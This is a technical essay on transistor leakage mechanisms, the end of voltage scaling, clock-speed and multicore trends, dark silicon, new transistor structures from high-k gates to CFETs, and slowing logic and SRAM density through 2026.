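Gielen and colleagues use the following approximation for the gate current, where W is the width of the transistor, V the voltage across the oxide and t its thickness:

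I_gate = K × W × (V/t)² × e^(−αt/V)

K and α are constants that engineers fit to measurements. The formula suggests that a lower voltage would reduce gate leakage sharply, but Taur found that it helps little in very thin oxides. This is probably because the two cases involve different kinds of tunnelling. The formula has the form physicists use for thicker oxides, in which a strong field tilts the barrier and electrons tunnel through only part of it. *A Novel Methodlogy for Thermal Analysis & 3-Dimensional Memory Integration* (Cherian, Augustine and colleagues, 2011) places this process mainly in oxides of 5 to 10 nanometres. In thinner oxides, electrons tunnel through the whole layer, and the thickness matters much more than the voltage.

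A thicker oxide would solve the problem of gate leakage but weaken the gate's control of the channel. In 2003 Kim and colleagues expected new insulating materials to bring this leakage under control by 2010.

### Tunnelling where the drain meets the silicon

Heavy doping (adding more impurities) keeps the drain's field away from the channel, but it opens another path for leakage. Electrons in silicon can occupy two ranges of energy, the valence band, which is almost full, and the conduction band, which is almost empty in undoped silicon. They cannot occupy the gap between them. A positive voltage on the drain lowers the energy levels there until its empty conduction band is level with the full valence band of the silicon beside it. Electrons can then tunnel sideways from the valence band to the conduction band. *An Improved Physics Based Numerical Model of Tunnel FET Using 2D NEGF* (Hussain,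 2017) describes this process, which is called band-to-band tunnelling.

The barrier is the depletion region between the drain and the silicon around it. Quadrupling the concentration of impurities halves the width of this region, and tunnelling increases exponentially as the barrier gets thinner. De expected the leakage to become significant as the concentration near the junction approached 5 × 10¹⁸ impurity atoms per cubic centimetre, or about one for every 10,000 silicon atoms.

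Taur was less worried about band-to-band tunnelling. In a design for a transistor with a 25-nanometre channel, doped even more heavily in places, the strongest field at the drain would drive a current of about 1 ampere per square centimetre. But the field is that strong only in a very small region, which would leak about 0.25 nanoamperes per micrometre of transistor width if it were 25 nanometres deep. De put subthreshold leakage in fast processors at 100 to 1,000 nanoamperes per micrometre, at least 400 times as much. Tunnelling was therefore a small part of the total leakage in fast chips, but it limited how far engineers could use doping to control short channels.

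### Tunnelling from source to drain

When the channel is short enough, electrons can also tunnel directly from source to drain, through the barrier that the gate has raised. A higher threshold voltage reduces this tunneling less than it reduces the flow of electrons over the barrier.

By a rough calculation, electrons are more likely to tunnel through the barrier than to go over it when it is shorter than about 4.6 nanometres. If the barrier is 0.3 electronvolts high, about one electron in 110,000 has enough thermal energy to go over it at room temperature. The chance of tunnelling through a rectangular barrier of that height is about e^(−2.5L), where L is the barrier's length in nanometres, if electrons move through silicon as though they had a fifth of their normal mass. Real barriers are rounded, which makes them thinner near the top and lets tunnelling contribute at somewhat longer gates.

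More detailed studies give similar lengths. *Nanoscale Field-Effect Transistors* found that silicon transistors for logic could work at room temperature with channels as short as about 10 nanometres. *Shrinking limits of silicon MOSFET's* simulated gates of 3 to 10 nanometres and found that tunnelling can dominate in part of that range. According to *A Compact Model of Silicon-Based Nanowire Field Effect Transistor for Circuit Simulation* (2014), tunnelling markedly worsens S below 10 nanometres, but researchers still disagreed about whether tunnelling or the gate's loss of control over the channel would stop shrinking first. These results suggest that at room temperature, direct tunnelling starts to matter at gate lengths just under 10 nanometres and should dominate at around 5.

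These are gate lengths, which can be very different from the length in a process's name. The 65-nanometre transistors of 2005, for example, had 35-nanometre gates.

Cooling greatly reduces subthreshold leakage but does not stop tunnelling. In the rough calculation, the length below which tunnelling dominates rises from 4.6 nanometres at room temperature to about 14 nanometres at 100 kelvin, because so few electrons can then go over the barrier. Taur's design for a 10-nanometre transistor at 100 kelvin came with a warning that tunnelling from source to drain might become its main leakage.

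### Heat that produces more heat

A hot transistor leaks more because S grows in proportion to absolute temperature and the threshold voltage falls as silicon warms. For example, a transistor with a threshold of 0.3 volts and an S of 85 millivolts at 25°C has an S of 106 millivolts at 100°C. The increase in S alone raises leakage fivefold. If the threshold also falls by 50 millivolts, leakage rises 15-fold in total, doubling about every 19°C.

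The extra leakage turns into heat, which warms the chip further. Cherian and colleagues give the rise in a chip's temperature above its surroundings as

ΔT = R_th × P / A

where P is power, A is the chip's area and R_th measures how strongly the package and cooler resist the flow of heat. In the table below, a chip of one square centimetre sits in air at 40°C, and each watt warms it by 0.5°C. Its dynamic power is 60 watts, which would bring it to 70°C if it did not leak. Leakage doubles with every 20°C.

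| Leakage if the chip stayed at 70°C | Leakage once the temperature settles | Final temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 5 watts | 5.5 watts | 73°C |
| 10 watts | 12.4 watts | 76°C |
| 15 watts | 22 watts | 81°C |
| 20 watts | 40 watts | 90°C |
| 25 watts | Never settles | Keeps rising |

At low leakage the feedback adds little, because each round of extra heat is much smaller than the one before. At 20 watts it doubles the loss. Above about 21 watts no stable temperature exists, and the chip keeps heating up until something slows it down or damages it. Kim and colleagues warned of this thermal runaway. A better cooler lowers the leakage as well as the temperature. If each watt warmed the chip by only 0.25°C, the 40 watts in the fourth row would fall to about 13.

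A leakage estimate that assumes a fixed temperature can therefore be far too low. In *A Statistical Framework for Estimation of Full-Chip Leakage-Power Distribution Under Parameter Variations*, Dadgour, Lin and Banerjee (2007) presented their method as the first of its kind to include this coupling between temperature and leakage.

### Why uneven thresholds raise the average

The impurity atoms that set a transistor's threshold land at random places in the silicon. Their number varies from one transistor to the next by about the square root of the average, according to Gielen and colleagues. A channel that averages 1,000 impurity atoms typically has 32 more or fewer, or 3 percent. One that averages 50 typically has seven more or fewer, or 14 percent. Smaller transistors have fewer of these atoms, so their thresholds are less predictable, even if the factory makes every dimension perfectly.

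Taur cites simulations of a 25-nanometre transistor in which the threshold typically varied by 10 millivolts in a device one micrometre wide. In the transistors of memory cells, which are a tenth as wide, it varied by about 32 millivolts. A memory of 100 million bits has so many cells that designers must allow for deviations six times the typical size, or nearly 200 millivolts. This is about equal to the lowest threshold Taur considered practical.

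This spread raises total leakage, because leakage depends exponentially on the threshold. Suppose one transistor has a threshold 50 millivolts too high and another has one 50 millivolts too low. With S at 85 millivolts, they leak 0.26 and 3.9 times the normal amount, which averages 2.1. The leaky transistor adds far more than the other saves. If thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation σ, the average leakage is multiplied by

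e^((σ × ln 10 / S)² / 2)

A σ of 10 millivolts adds about 4 percent to the leakage. At 32 millivolts it adds around 45 percent, and at 50 it multiplies leakage by 2.5.

Leakage also varies from chip to chip. In 2006, Dennard and colleagues reported a tenfold range among chips from a typical factory, which corresponds to a difference of about 100 millivolts in threshold voltage at high temperature. To keep the leakiest chips within their power limit, a manufacturer has to raise the threshold of all of them, which slows the rest. In the researchers' model, chips made without this variation could run at a lower supply voltage and use half as much energy per operation at the same speed.

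### Where a lower voltage stops saving power

A chip with a lower supply voltage keeps its speed only if its threshold voltage falls too, so each cut in supply voltage reduces dynamic power but increases leakage. The table shows the total power, calculated with Kim and colleagues' formula for frequency. It starts from an imaginary chip with a supply of 1.2 volts, a threshold of 0.35 volts, 50 watts of dynamic power and 5 watts of leakage. Speed is the same in every row, and leakage rises tenfold for each 100-millivolt drop in the threshold, as Taur estimated for a hot chip.

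| Supply voltage | Threshold voltage | Dynamic power | Leakage power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 V | 0.44 V | 68 W | 0.7 W | 69 W |
| 1.3 V | 0.40 V | 59 W | 1.9 W | 61 W |
| 1.2 V | 0.35 V | 50 W | 5 W | 55 W |
| 1.1 V | 0.31 V | 42 W | 13 W | 55 W |
| 1.0 V | 0.26 V | 35 W | 32 W | 67 W |
| 0.9 V | 0.22 V | 28 W | 77 W | 105 W |

Each cut in voltage from 1.4 down to 1.2 volts saves more dynamic power than it adds in leakage. Total power is lowest between 1.1 and 1.2 volts, where leakage is roughly 10 to 25 percent of the total. At 0.9 volts the chip uses nearly twice as much power as at 1.2 volts for the same work. High leakage was therefore partly a choice, because designers accepted it as long as lowering the voltage saved more power than the leakage added.

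In 2006, Dennard and colleagues concluded that fast chips had reached the limit of useful voltage reduction in the 90-nanometre generation, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts. Lowering the supply and threshold voltages again for the next generation would have raised total power at a given performance.

The best voltages depend on what the chip is for. A circuit that switches rarely has little dynamic power to save, so it needs a higher threshold than a busy processor. *Device scaling limits of Si MOSFETs and their application dependencies* (2001) therefore concluded that scaling ends at different points for memory, portable devices and fast logic. Manufacturers could go on shrinking the transistors in fast processors, but with the voltage fixed and clock frequencies rising as before, each generation would have doubled the power density.

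## After voltage stopped falling: clock speeds, cores and new transistor shapes since 2004

Constant-field scaling needs a lower supply voltage in every generation. But from the 90-nanometre generation on, fast chips stayed near 1 volt, because a lower threshold voltage would have wasted more power through leakage than it saved. Horowitz and colleagues found the best compromise when leakage was about 30 percent of switching power, though the energy used changes by less than 10 percent when leakage is anywhere between 20 and 100 percent of switching power.

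At a fixed voltage, power density doubles with each generation if clock speeds keep rising as before, and rises by about 40 percent if they stay the same. The industry first responded by holding clock speeds down, but this was not enough to keep power density from rising.

### The processors Intel cancelled

In May 2004, Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to its Pentium 4, along with a related server chip called Jayhawk. *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon* (Burt, 2004) reported that the company was bringing forward dual-core processors instead. IT World Canada reported that an Intel spokesman denied any engineering difficulty, but it also mentioned reports that both chips used even more power than Prescott, the 90-nanometre Pentium 4. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked the decision to trouble making high-frequency chips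 at 90 nanometres.

In October, Intel also gave up on a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4. The Register (2004) reported that Intel would add cache (fast memory on the chip) and put more research into dual-core processors. That left 3.8 gigahertz as the company's top speed. In *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, Gruener reported that speeds had increased more than 750-fold since the 5-megahertz 8088 of 1979, which works out to one doubling every 2.6 years.

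TU Wien's *CPU clock speed* lists the fastest chip that each design reached in each process, which is a better guide than launch speeds.

| Process | Processor | Top clock speed | Gain over the previous process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | Pentium II | 0.30 GHz | |
| 250 nm | Pentium III | 0.60 GHz | 2.0 times |
| 180 nm | Pentium III | 1.10 GHz | 1.8 times |
| 180 nm | Pentium 4 | 2.00 GHz | (new design) |
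| 130 nm | Pentium 4 | 3.47 GHz | 1.7 times |
| 90 nm | Pentium 4 | 3.80 GHz | 1.1 times |
| 65 nm | Pentium 4 | 3.80 GHz | none |

Transistors kept getting faster, but Danowitz and colleagues found that designers had stopped dividing the work of each instruction into ever shorter stages. The 80386 of 1985 handled an instruction in two stages and Prescott in more than 30. Short stages allow a fast clock but waste energy, so later processors do more in each one. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) also names power as the main reason clock frequencies stopped rising.

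Sources date the plateau in clock speed anywhere from 2000 (Danowitz and colleagues) to 2007 (The Shape of Code). In 2024, Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts on its best cores, 1.6 times the speed of 2004. At the earlier rate, speed would have increased about 200-fold over those 20 years.

### Two slow cores instead of one fast one

The faster a circuit already runs, the more energy it takes to speed it up further. Horowitz and colleagues modelled a 90-nanometre circuit in which a small gain in performance takes about 60 times as much energy at a supply of 1 volt as at 0.55 volts. Two slower cores can therefore do more work than one fast core on the same power.

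By the frequency formula from Kim and colleagues, a core with a threshold of 0.35 volts slows by 24 percent when its supply is lowered from 1.2 to 0.9 volts, and its dynamic power falls by 57 percent. Two of these slower cores together do 51 percent more work than the original core at 1.2 volts and use 15 percent less dynamic power, but they leak more because they have twice as many transistors.

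Dennard and colleagues worked out a similar plan for successive chip generations in 2006. If the voltage fell modestly between the 65- and 32-nanometre generations, a chip could hold four times as many processors, each about 32 percent faster, without using more power. The plan required manufacturers to reduce the variation in threshold voltage between transistors, because a circuit at low voltage slows greatly if its threshold is slightly too high.

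Software benefits from multiple cores only if it splits its work between them, but processors also improved in ways that didn't require more cores or a faster clock. The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) examined results for 9,161 processors on a standard set of test programs. Scores kept rising between 2017 and 2024, and the article suggests this may be due to larger caches, faster memory access and better prediction of which instructions come next.

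### The dark silicon forecast

By 2011 it was unclear how long chipmakers could keep adding cores. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011), Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues forecast how much of a future chip would have to stay switched off, or "dark", to keep the chip within its power limit.

They combined three models. The first projected the size, speed and power of transistors down to 8 nanometres, once from the optimistic industry roadmap and once from more cautious figures by Borkar. The second used data from 152 real processors to find the least area and power a core needs for a given performance. The third estimated how fast chips with many such cores would run 12 parallel test programs. Every chip was limited to the power and area of a four-core Intel processor of the 45-nanometre generation: 125 watts and 111 square millimetres for the cores, excluding the large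 caches.

In one of their examples, a core of Intel's Core 2 Duo T9900 covered 22.3 square millimetres and used 15.6 watts. The chip's area budget had room for nearly five such cores and its power budget could run eight, so every core that fit could run. Based on the roadmap's figures, the same core at 8 nanometres would cover 0.71 square millimetres and use 1.88 watts. The chip would then have room for 156 cores but power for only about 67, so 57 percent of the area would have to stay dark, or unpowered.

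In the models, even the best designs overall had to keep 21 percent of the chip powered off at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8. Average performance rose 7.9-fold by 2024 under the roadmap's transistor projections and 3.7-fold under the cautious ones. Doubling in each of five generations would have given a 32-fold increase. The abstract describes the shortfall as "a nearly 24-fold gap", but 24 is the difference between 32 and 7.9, and their ratio is about four.

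Power was only half of the problem. By Amdahl's law, a program of which a fraction f can run in parallel on N cores speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

If 95 percent of a program runs in parallel, 64 cores make it only about 15 times faster, because the remaining 5 percent still runs on one core. Eight of the 12 test programs ran no more than ten times faster even with practically unlimited power. The models stopped adding cores once doubling their number improved performance by less than 10 percent, so some of the "dark" area in the forecast is silicon that the programs could not use, however much power was available.

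### What became of the forecast

*Power challenges may end the multicore era*, by the same group, repeated the forecast that up to 50 percent of a chip would be dark within three process generations. The percentages are hard to check because nobody publishes the dark share of commercial chips, but it is clear whether several of the assumptions behind them held.

The roadmap's forecast for transistors was far too optimistic. With the transistors it projected for 2024, a Core 2 Duo would have run at 11.8 gigahertz, nearly twice the best speed Intel reached. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had said they trusted the cautious version of the forecast more.

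The fixed power budget did not last either. AMD's largest server processor of 2024 is rated at 500 watts and has 192 cores on a dozen pieces of silicon, plus a separate connecting chip. That is 48 cores for every 125 watts, within the model's typical result of fewer than 64. The forecast was therefore reasonable for a given amount of power, and manufacturers exceeded its core count by selling chips that use more power and more silicon.

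Designers can also stay within a power limit by running every core more slowly, so they don't have to switch any off. Server processors with many cores do have lower clock speeds than desktop ones. Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar objected within months to the idea that cores must be switched off, in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (2011).

The result also depended on which programs were tested. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried ray tracing, a graphics task that splits into thousands of independent pieces, the best 8-nanometre chip had 4,864 cores and only 8 percent dark silicon. Neural networks are much closer to ray tracing than to the 12 test programs, because training and running them mostly means doing the same arithmetic on large blocks of numbers.

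Their gloomiest suggestion was that the economic case for new processes might collapse within three to five years and end Moore's law, but this did not happen. Some designers filled the spare area with circuits specialised for one task, which need less energy per operation. But specialisation is no substitute for better transistors. A study of such circuits, summarised in course slides from the University of Wisconsin-Madison (2019), attributed almost all their real gains over time to transistor scaling.

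### A thicker insulator and a metal gate

While processor designers were adding cores, process engineers worked to reduce leakage one source at a time, starting with tunnelling through the gate insulator. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007) describes how Intel thinned its silicon dioxide insulator to 1.2 nanometres in the 90-nanometre generation and kept that thickness in the next. Electrons had begun to leak through the insulator in chips made in 2001, and two years later the current was about 100 times as large.

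The gate's control over the channel depends on the capacitance of the insulator, which is proportional to k/d. The thickness is d, and k, the dielectric constant, measures how strongly the material responds to an electric field. Silicon dioxide has a k of about 4, so a material with a k of 20 can be five times as thick (6 nanometres instead of 1.2) and give the gate the same control. Tunnelling depends on the actual thickness, so it drops steeply with the thicker layer.

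Finding a suitable high-k insulator took about a decade. Intel's first test layers trapped charge in tiny gaps and pockets. Its engineers fixed this by depositing compounds of hafnium and zirconium one atomic layer at a time, but the resulting transistors were slow and hard to turn on. A high-k material responds strongly to an electric field because its charges shift easily, but those charges also vibrate and knock electrons in the channel off course. A metal gate screens out these vibrations because it holds hundreds of times more electrons than a silicon one. It also bonds better with the insulator, which lowered the voltage needed to turn the transistors on (the threshold voltage).

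Intel launched the first processors with hafnium insulators and metal gates in November 2007 (*Sixteen Eco-Friendly, Faster and 'Cooler' Chips*). Intel reported that the new process cut gate leakage more than tenfold compared with the previous one, and that designers could also have either 20 percent more drive current, the current a transistor carries when on, or a fivefold reduction in leakage from source to drain. Switching power fell by about 30 percent, which Intel attributed to the smaller transistors. The new insulator reduced leakage through the gate but did not change the 60-millivolt minimum of the subthreshold swing.

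### Gates on three sides, then on four

The next problem was the drain's influence on a short channel. In a flat transistor, the gate controls the silicon just below the surface, but current can leak along deeper paths. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin, and the gate covers its top and both sides, so no part of the fin is far from the gate. The gate can also empty the whole fin of mobile charge, which makes the depletion capacitance C_d in the formula n = 1 + C_d/C_ox nearly zero and brings the subthreshold swing close to its minimum.

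Electronic Design's *Moore's Law Continues With 22nm 3D Transistors* explains that a designer can use the steeper swing to reduce leakage or to lower the threshold voltage. Intel announced its 3D transistors in 2011 for its 22-nanometre process. They were up to 37 percent faster at low voltage than its flat 32-nanometre transistors, or used less than half the power at the same performance. Intel's *Revolutionary 22nm Transistor Technology* put the added cost at 2 to 3 percent.

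Real World Tech's *Intel's 22nm Tri-Gate Transistors* estimated that a chip could keep its frequency while its supply fell from 1 volt to 0.8. That would cut dynamic power by 36 percent, so Intel's higher figure implies a slightly larger voltage cut or smaller capacitances. FinFETs therefore allowed a little more of the voltage scaling that had stopped in the 90-nanometre generation. The gain could not be repeated, because their subthreshold swing was already near the room-temperature limit of about 60 millivolts per tenfold change in current.

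Fins reached a limit when factories could not make them much thinner. A gate-all-around transistor replaces the fin with a stack of horizontal silicon sheets. The factory grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches away the silicon-germanium, and fills the gaps with insulator and gate metal, so that the gate surrounds every sheet. According to *The near-term logic technology roadmap*, from the Belgian chip research centre imec, manufacturers adopted this design to keep shrinking logic and memory cells. The design also gives the gate better control of short channels. Widening the sheets lets them carry more current but takes up more space.

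Samsung began using gate-all-around transistors in 2022, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Future of the Transistor*. TSMC followed at the end of 2025 with its 2-nanometre process, N2. TSMC advertises 10 to 15 percent more speed than its last FinFET generation at the same power, or 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. These figures reflect the whole process, not just the change in transistor shape, and are smaller than those Intel gave for the first FinFETs.

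Future versions may only maintain speed. To place transistors closer together, imec has designed the forksheet, in which an insulating wall separates neighbouring stacks of sheets. The first version left one edge of each sheet without a gate, which weakened the gate's control of the channel. In the second, the gate wraps partly around that edge, which raised the current by about 25 percent in simulations. Even so, imec expects A10 chips, two generations after N2, to need this design just to match the circuit speed of earlier generations.

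### Stacking the two types of transistor

CMOS logic needs two types of transistor, n and p, which normally sit side by side. A complementary FET, or CFET, stacks one on top of the other to save area. It does not close any leakage path that gate-all-around transistors leave open. Imec expects manufacturers to adopt CFETs from the A7 generation, the one after A10.

imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* (February 2026) simulated a simple test circuit under a limit on power density. An A7 version could match the speed of N2 if designers reduced unwanted capacitance around the gate. Two generations later the circuit also needed a forksheet design and silicon crystals turned in different directions for the two types, because electrons and positive charges move fastest along different directions of the crystal. To make this possible, imec grew the two sets of layers on separate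 wafers and bonded them together. It built working pairs of transistors this way.

The lower transistor in a CFET is harder to connect than the upper one. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* (September 2026) reports an improved way to connect to it from the back of the wafer, using an insulating layer that stops unwanted crystal growth from the silicon below.

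| Lower transistor | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Drive current | 1 | about 5 |
| Access resistance (ohm-micrometres) | 1,753 | 378 |
| Share of devices that work | 45% | 85% |

These are large improvements in a laboratory device that is still far from a product. If 85 percent of devices work, a circuit that needs ten of them works about one time in five, and a processor needs billions of working devices. imec also showed a way to adjust the threshold voltage without overheating the stack, but so far the shift is only about 30 millivolts. At a swing of 70 millivolts, that changes leakage by a factor of 2.7, but chips routinely combine transistors whose leakage differs tenfold or more.

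### Channels a few atoms thick

A thinner channel is easier for the gate to control, as in the 1-nanometre fin that Luisier and colleagues simulated. But electrons move much less easily through silicon thinner than about 5 nanometres. Some crystals, such as molybdenum disulfide, naturally form sheets only three atoms thick and still conduct well.

SemiAnalysis describes results from late 2022 that show the promise and difficulty of making transistor channels from sheet materials. An Intel transistor with a molybdenum disulfide channel and contacts 25 nanometres apart had a swing of about 75 millivolts. Good sheets have to be grown above 600°C, usually on sapphire, and moving them to a silicon wafer left residue and made Intel's sheets peel at the contacts. TSMC reported what it described as record contact resistances of 750 and 1,800 ohm-micrometres for the two transistor types, compared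 with about 380 for imec's rebuilt CFET, which is made of ordinary silicon materials.

The article calls such materials inevitable, though one of the companies behind it sells a machine for transferring them. It also quotes an imec executive's rule of thumb that a new device takes about 20 years to go from demonstration to manufacturing. Because these transistors still work by raising and lowering a barrier, they can approach 60 millivolts but not go below it.

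### Switches meant to beat 60 millivolts

A tunnel transistor uses electron tunneling, a source of leakage in ordinary transistors, as its working current. Its source has the opposite doping to its drain, and the gate shifts the channel's energy levels until electrons can tunnel from the source's valence band into the channel's conduction band. The gap above the valence band holds no electrons, which cuts off the energetic electrons that leak over the barrier in an ordinary transistor.

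Tunnel transistors carry little current when switched on, because all of it has to tunnel. In 2016, researchers at Lund University in Sweden built one with a swing of 48 millivolts. It carried 10 microamperes per micrometre of width at 0.3 volts, 10,000 times its off-state current. Fast silicon transistors carry roughly 100 times as much at about 0.7 volts. Since delay is proportional to CV/I, the tunnel transistor would be around 40 times slower at the same capacitance. The low swing also held for only part of the range, since a 10,000-fold change over 0.3 volts averages 75 millivolts for each factor of ten. Defects in the crystal add leakage, and standard factories do not build logic from the compounds of indium, gallium, arsenic and antimony used in the Lund device.

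The earlier formula keeps n from falling below 1 only if both capacitances are positive, so a negative capacitance can bring it below 1. In 2008, Sayeef Salahuddin and Supriyo Datta proposed adding a ferroelectric layer to the gate. The internal charges in a ferroelectric material can flip from one direction to the other, and while they flip, the charge on the layer can rise as the voltage across it falls. The barrier would then move further than the gate voltage does.

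On its own, a ferroelectric tends to reverse its polarization completely, which makes a transistor turn on and off at different voltages. Researchers still disagree about whether the steep swings in some experiments come from this reversal or from a stable effect. Fin and sheet transistors have also removed most of the possible gain, because a negative C_ox lowers n = 1 + C_d/C_ox only in proportion to C_d, which is almost zero in these designs.

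Neither switch, then, has offered a low swing and a large current together in a device that a factory can make by the billion.

### Heat in 2025 and 2026

With the voltage nearly fixed, AI accelerators (processors built for neural networks) have gained performance partly by using more power. Nvidia rates its 2022 H100 at up to 700 watts and its 2025 Blackwell Ultra at up to 1,400. Press reports put its 2026 Rubin processor at 1,800 to 2,300 watts. The table compares these chips with the last Pentium 4 of the 90-nanometre generation. The accelerators' power figures include the memory in the same package, so the last column somewhat overstates how hot their main silicon runs.

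| Processor | Power (watts) | Main silicon (cm²) | Watts per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium 4, 3.8 GHz (2004) | 115 | 1.1 | about 100 |
| H100 (2022) | 700 | 8.1 | about 85 |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 1,400 | about 16 | about 90 |
| Rubin (2026) | 1,800 to 2,300 | about 16 | about 110 to 140 |

Power density has hardly risen in two decades because manufacturers used slower clocks and better transistors. Total power has grown at least 12-fold over the same period because they also used far more silicon.

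That much heat in one place is hard to remove with air. Carrying away 1,400 watts with a coolant that warms by 10°C takes about 7,000 litres of air a minute, or two litres of water. Nvidia puts 72 Blackwell Ultra processors, which together use 100 kilowatts, into one rack and cools them with liquid that flows through metal plates on top of the chips. In 2006, Dennard and colleagues suggested running the liquid through tiny grooves in the back of the chip itself.

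Cooling has to improve as power density rises. If a chip warms by 0.5°C above its coolant for each watt per square centimetre, it runs 45°C above the coolant at 90 watts per square centimetre and 70°C above it at 140. With coolant at 40°C, the chip would reach 110°C at the higher power density. Halving the cooler's thermal resistance would bring that down to 75°C, and the lower temperature would also reduce leakage.

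A stalled voltage also makes it harder to get power into the chip. At 0.8 volts, a chip that uses 1,400 watts draws 1,750 amperes. Wiring with a resistance of only ten millionths of an ohm would turn about 31 watts into heat at that current, and doubling the current would quadruple the loss. Chips have traditionally carried power through the same layers of fine wiring as signals. Newer processes move the power wires to the back of the wafer, where they can be thicker and leave more room for signals at the front. Intel's 18A process, in production since 2025, works this way, and TSMC scheduled its version for late 2026.

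The factory reaches the transistors from behind by bonding the wafer to a second one and grinding away nearly all the silicon underneath. That silicon used to spread heat sideways from the busiest circuits. The bonding layers and the insulation between wires conduct heat badly. A micrometre of silicon dioxide resists heat flow about as much as 100 micrometres of silicon. Small hot spots get hotter, though average temperatures may change little.

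Stacking makes cooling harder because it adds heat without adding surface area to release it. Two layers of logic that each produce 100 watts per square centimetre need a cooler that can remove 200, and heat from the layer farther from the cooler has to pass through the other. A CFET has the same problem at nanometre scale because it stacks two transistors with an insulating layer between them. imec is considering a material that conducts heat better for the insulation below the stack.

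## Why density now grows more slowly: from 2010 to the roadmap for 2041

Manufacturers still fit more transistors into each square millimetre with every new process, but the gains have become smaller. Process names don't reflect this slowdown, because companies have kept reducing the number in the name at roughly the old rate. In September 2026 Apple announced a phone processor made with a "2-nanometre" process. According to Electronics For You's *Apple A20 Pro Brings 2nm Process Technology To Phones*, that label does not measure any part of a transistor. Three months earlier IBM (2026) had presented an experimental "0.7 nm" chip. One nanometre is about the width of five silicon atoms, and the gates of today's transistors are still more than 10 nanometres long.

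### How process names lost their meaning

*The Node Is Nonsense*, by the journalist Samuel Moore, explains how the names of chip manufacturing processes stopped matching their dimensions. Until the mid-1990s, the name gave both the gate length and half the distance from one wire to the next (the half-pitch), which were about equal. Each generation shrank both by roughly 30 percent, which doubled density. Manufacturers then shrank the gate length faster than the half-pitch to gain speed, so the 130-nanometre process had 70-nanometre gates. By 2011 the name no longer matched any dimension. Intel's 22-nanometre process, for example, had 26-nanometre gates, fins 8 nanometres wide, and a half-pitch of 40 nanometres.

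Companies also choose their names independently. Intel's "10-nanometre" process was slightly denser than the "7-nanometre" process of its competitor TSMC.

Paolo Gargini, who leads the industry's international roadmap, proposed replacing the name of each chip generation with three numbers: the gate pitch (the smallest centre-to-centre distance between neighbouring gates), the distance between neighbouring wires, and the number of layers of transistors.

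### Gate pitch times cell height

Designers build logic from standard cells, which are ready-made blocks such as a NAND gate (a simple logic gate with four transistors) or a flip-flop. The cells sit in rows and have the same height. Each cell is a whole number of gate pitches wide, and more complicated cells are wider. The basic unit of cell area is therefore the gate pitch multiplied by the cell height.

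Intel's Mark Bohr proposed a formula that turns this area into a transistor density. It gives a NAND gate a weight of 60 percent and a large flip-flop 40 percent. In most recent processes the NAND gate's four transistors take up three gate pitches, and the flip-flop's 32 transistors take up 19, so

density = (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) / (gate pitch × cell height)

The formula's numerator is about 1.47 transistors. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* applied the formula to microscope images of an Apple processor made with TSMC's 5-nanometre process, N5. The cells were 210 nanometres high and the gate pitch was 51 nanometres, which gives 138 million transistors per square millimetre. Many people had assumed 171 million, because TSMC had advertised a 1.8-fold gain over its 7-nanometre process. Apple's first N5 chip averaged 134 million, close to the calculated figure. TSMC had based the 1.8-fold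 figure on the area of a complete processor core, which designers can make smaller by accepting a lower speed.

Transistor density depends on the spacing between cells as well as their area. From N7 to N5, cell area shrank from 240 × 57 to 210 × 51 square nanometres, which alone would have raised density by 28 percent. Density rose by 52 percent because N5 also needs one gate pitch less to separate each cell from its neighbour. Fast chips use larger cells than the ones companies advertise. On N5, these larger cells measure 280 × 57 nanometres and hold 92 million transistors per square millimetre, a third fewer than the densest cells.

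### Measured density since 2015

The table follows TSMC's main processes. The figures for N7 and N5 come from applying Bohr's formula to cell dimensions. The N16 figure is derived from an example in WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022), and the N3E figure from TSMC's comparison with N5. For N2, the lower figure is an estimate reported in TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025), and the higher one is the N3E figure plus the 20 percent increase that TSMC claims for logic.

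| Process | Production began | Logic (million transistors per mm²) | SRAM cell (µm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N16 | 2015 | about 29 | |
| N7 | 2018 | 91 | 0.027 |
| N5 | 2020 | 138 | 0.021 |
| N3E | 2023–24 | about 215 | 0.021 |
| N2 | End of 2025 | 236 to 258 | 0.021 |

Transistor density rose eight- or ninefold between the 16 nm and 2 nm nodes, whereas it would have risen 64-fold if the node names were actual lengths. Density doubled about every 3.3 years, only a little slower than the doubling every 33 months that Burg and Ausubel found for Fairchild and Intel chips between the early 1970s and 2013.

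Most of the growth came early in the decade. Density tripled in the three years from N16 to N7, partly because N16 was barely denser than the process before it. From N5 to N2 it rose by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 in about five and a half years, or one doubling every six or seven years.

A higher estimate for N2 makes this slowdown look milder. TechInsights puts N2 at 313 million transistors per square millimetre and Intel's 18A at 238 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*. But Bohr's formula gives only 184 million for 18A, which has cells 160 nanometres high and a gate pitch of 50 nanometres. Both TechInsights figures are about 30 percent above the formula's results, so TechInsights probably counts differently, and its figures should not be compared with older ones calculated from the formula.

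### Memory cells that stopped shrinking

Processors keep data they need quickly in static random-access memory (SRAM), which usually stores each bit in six transistors. TSMC's SRAM cells shrank by 22 percent from its N7 process to N5, and have mostly stayed at 0.021 square micrometres since. An early version of its 3-nanometre process had a cell 5 percent smaller, but the company returned to the old size in N3E. Intel's 18A process also has a cell of 0.021 square micrometres, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025), so the plateau is not limited to TSMC.

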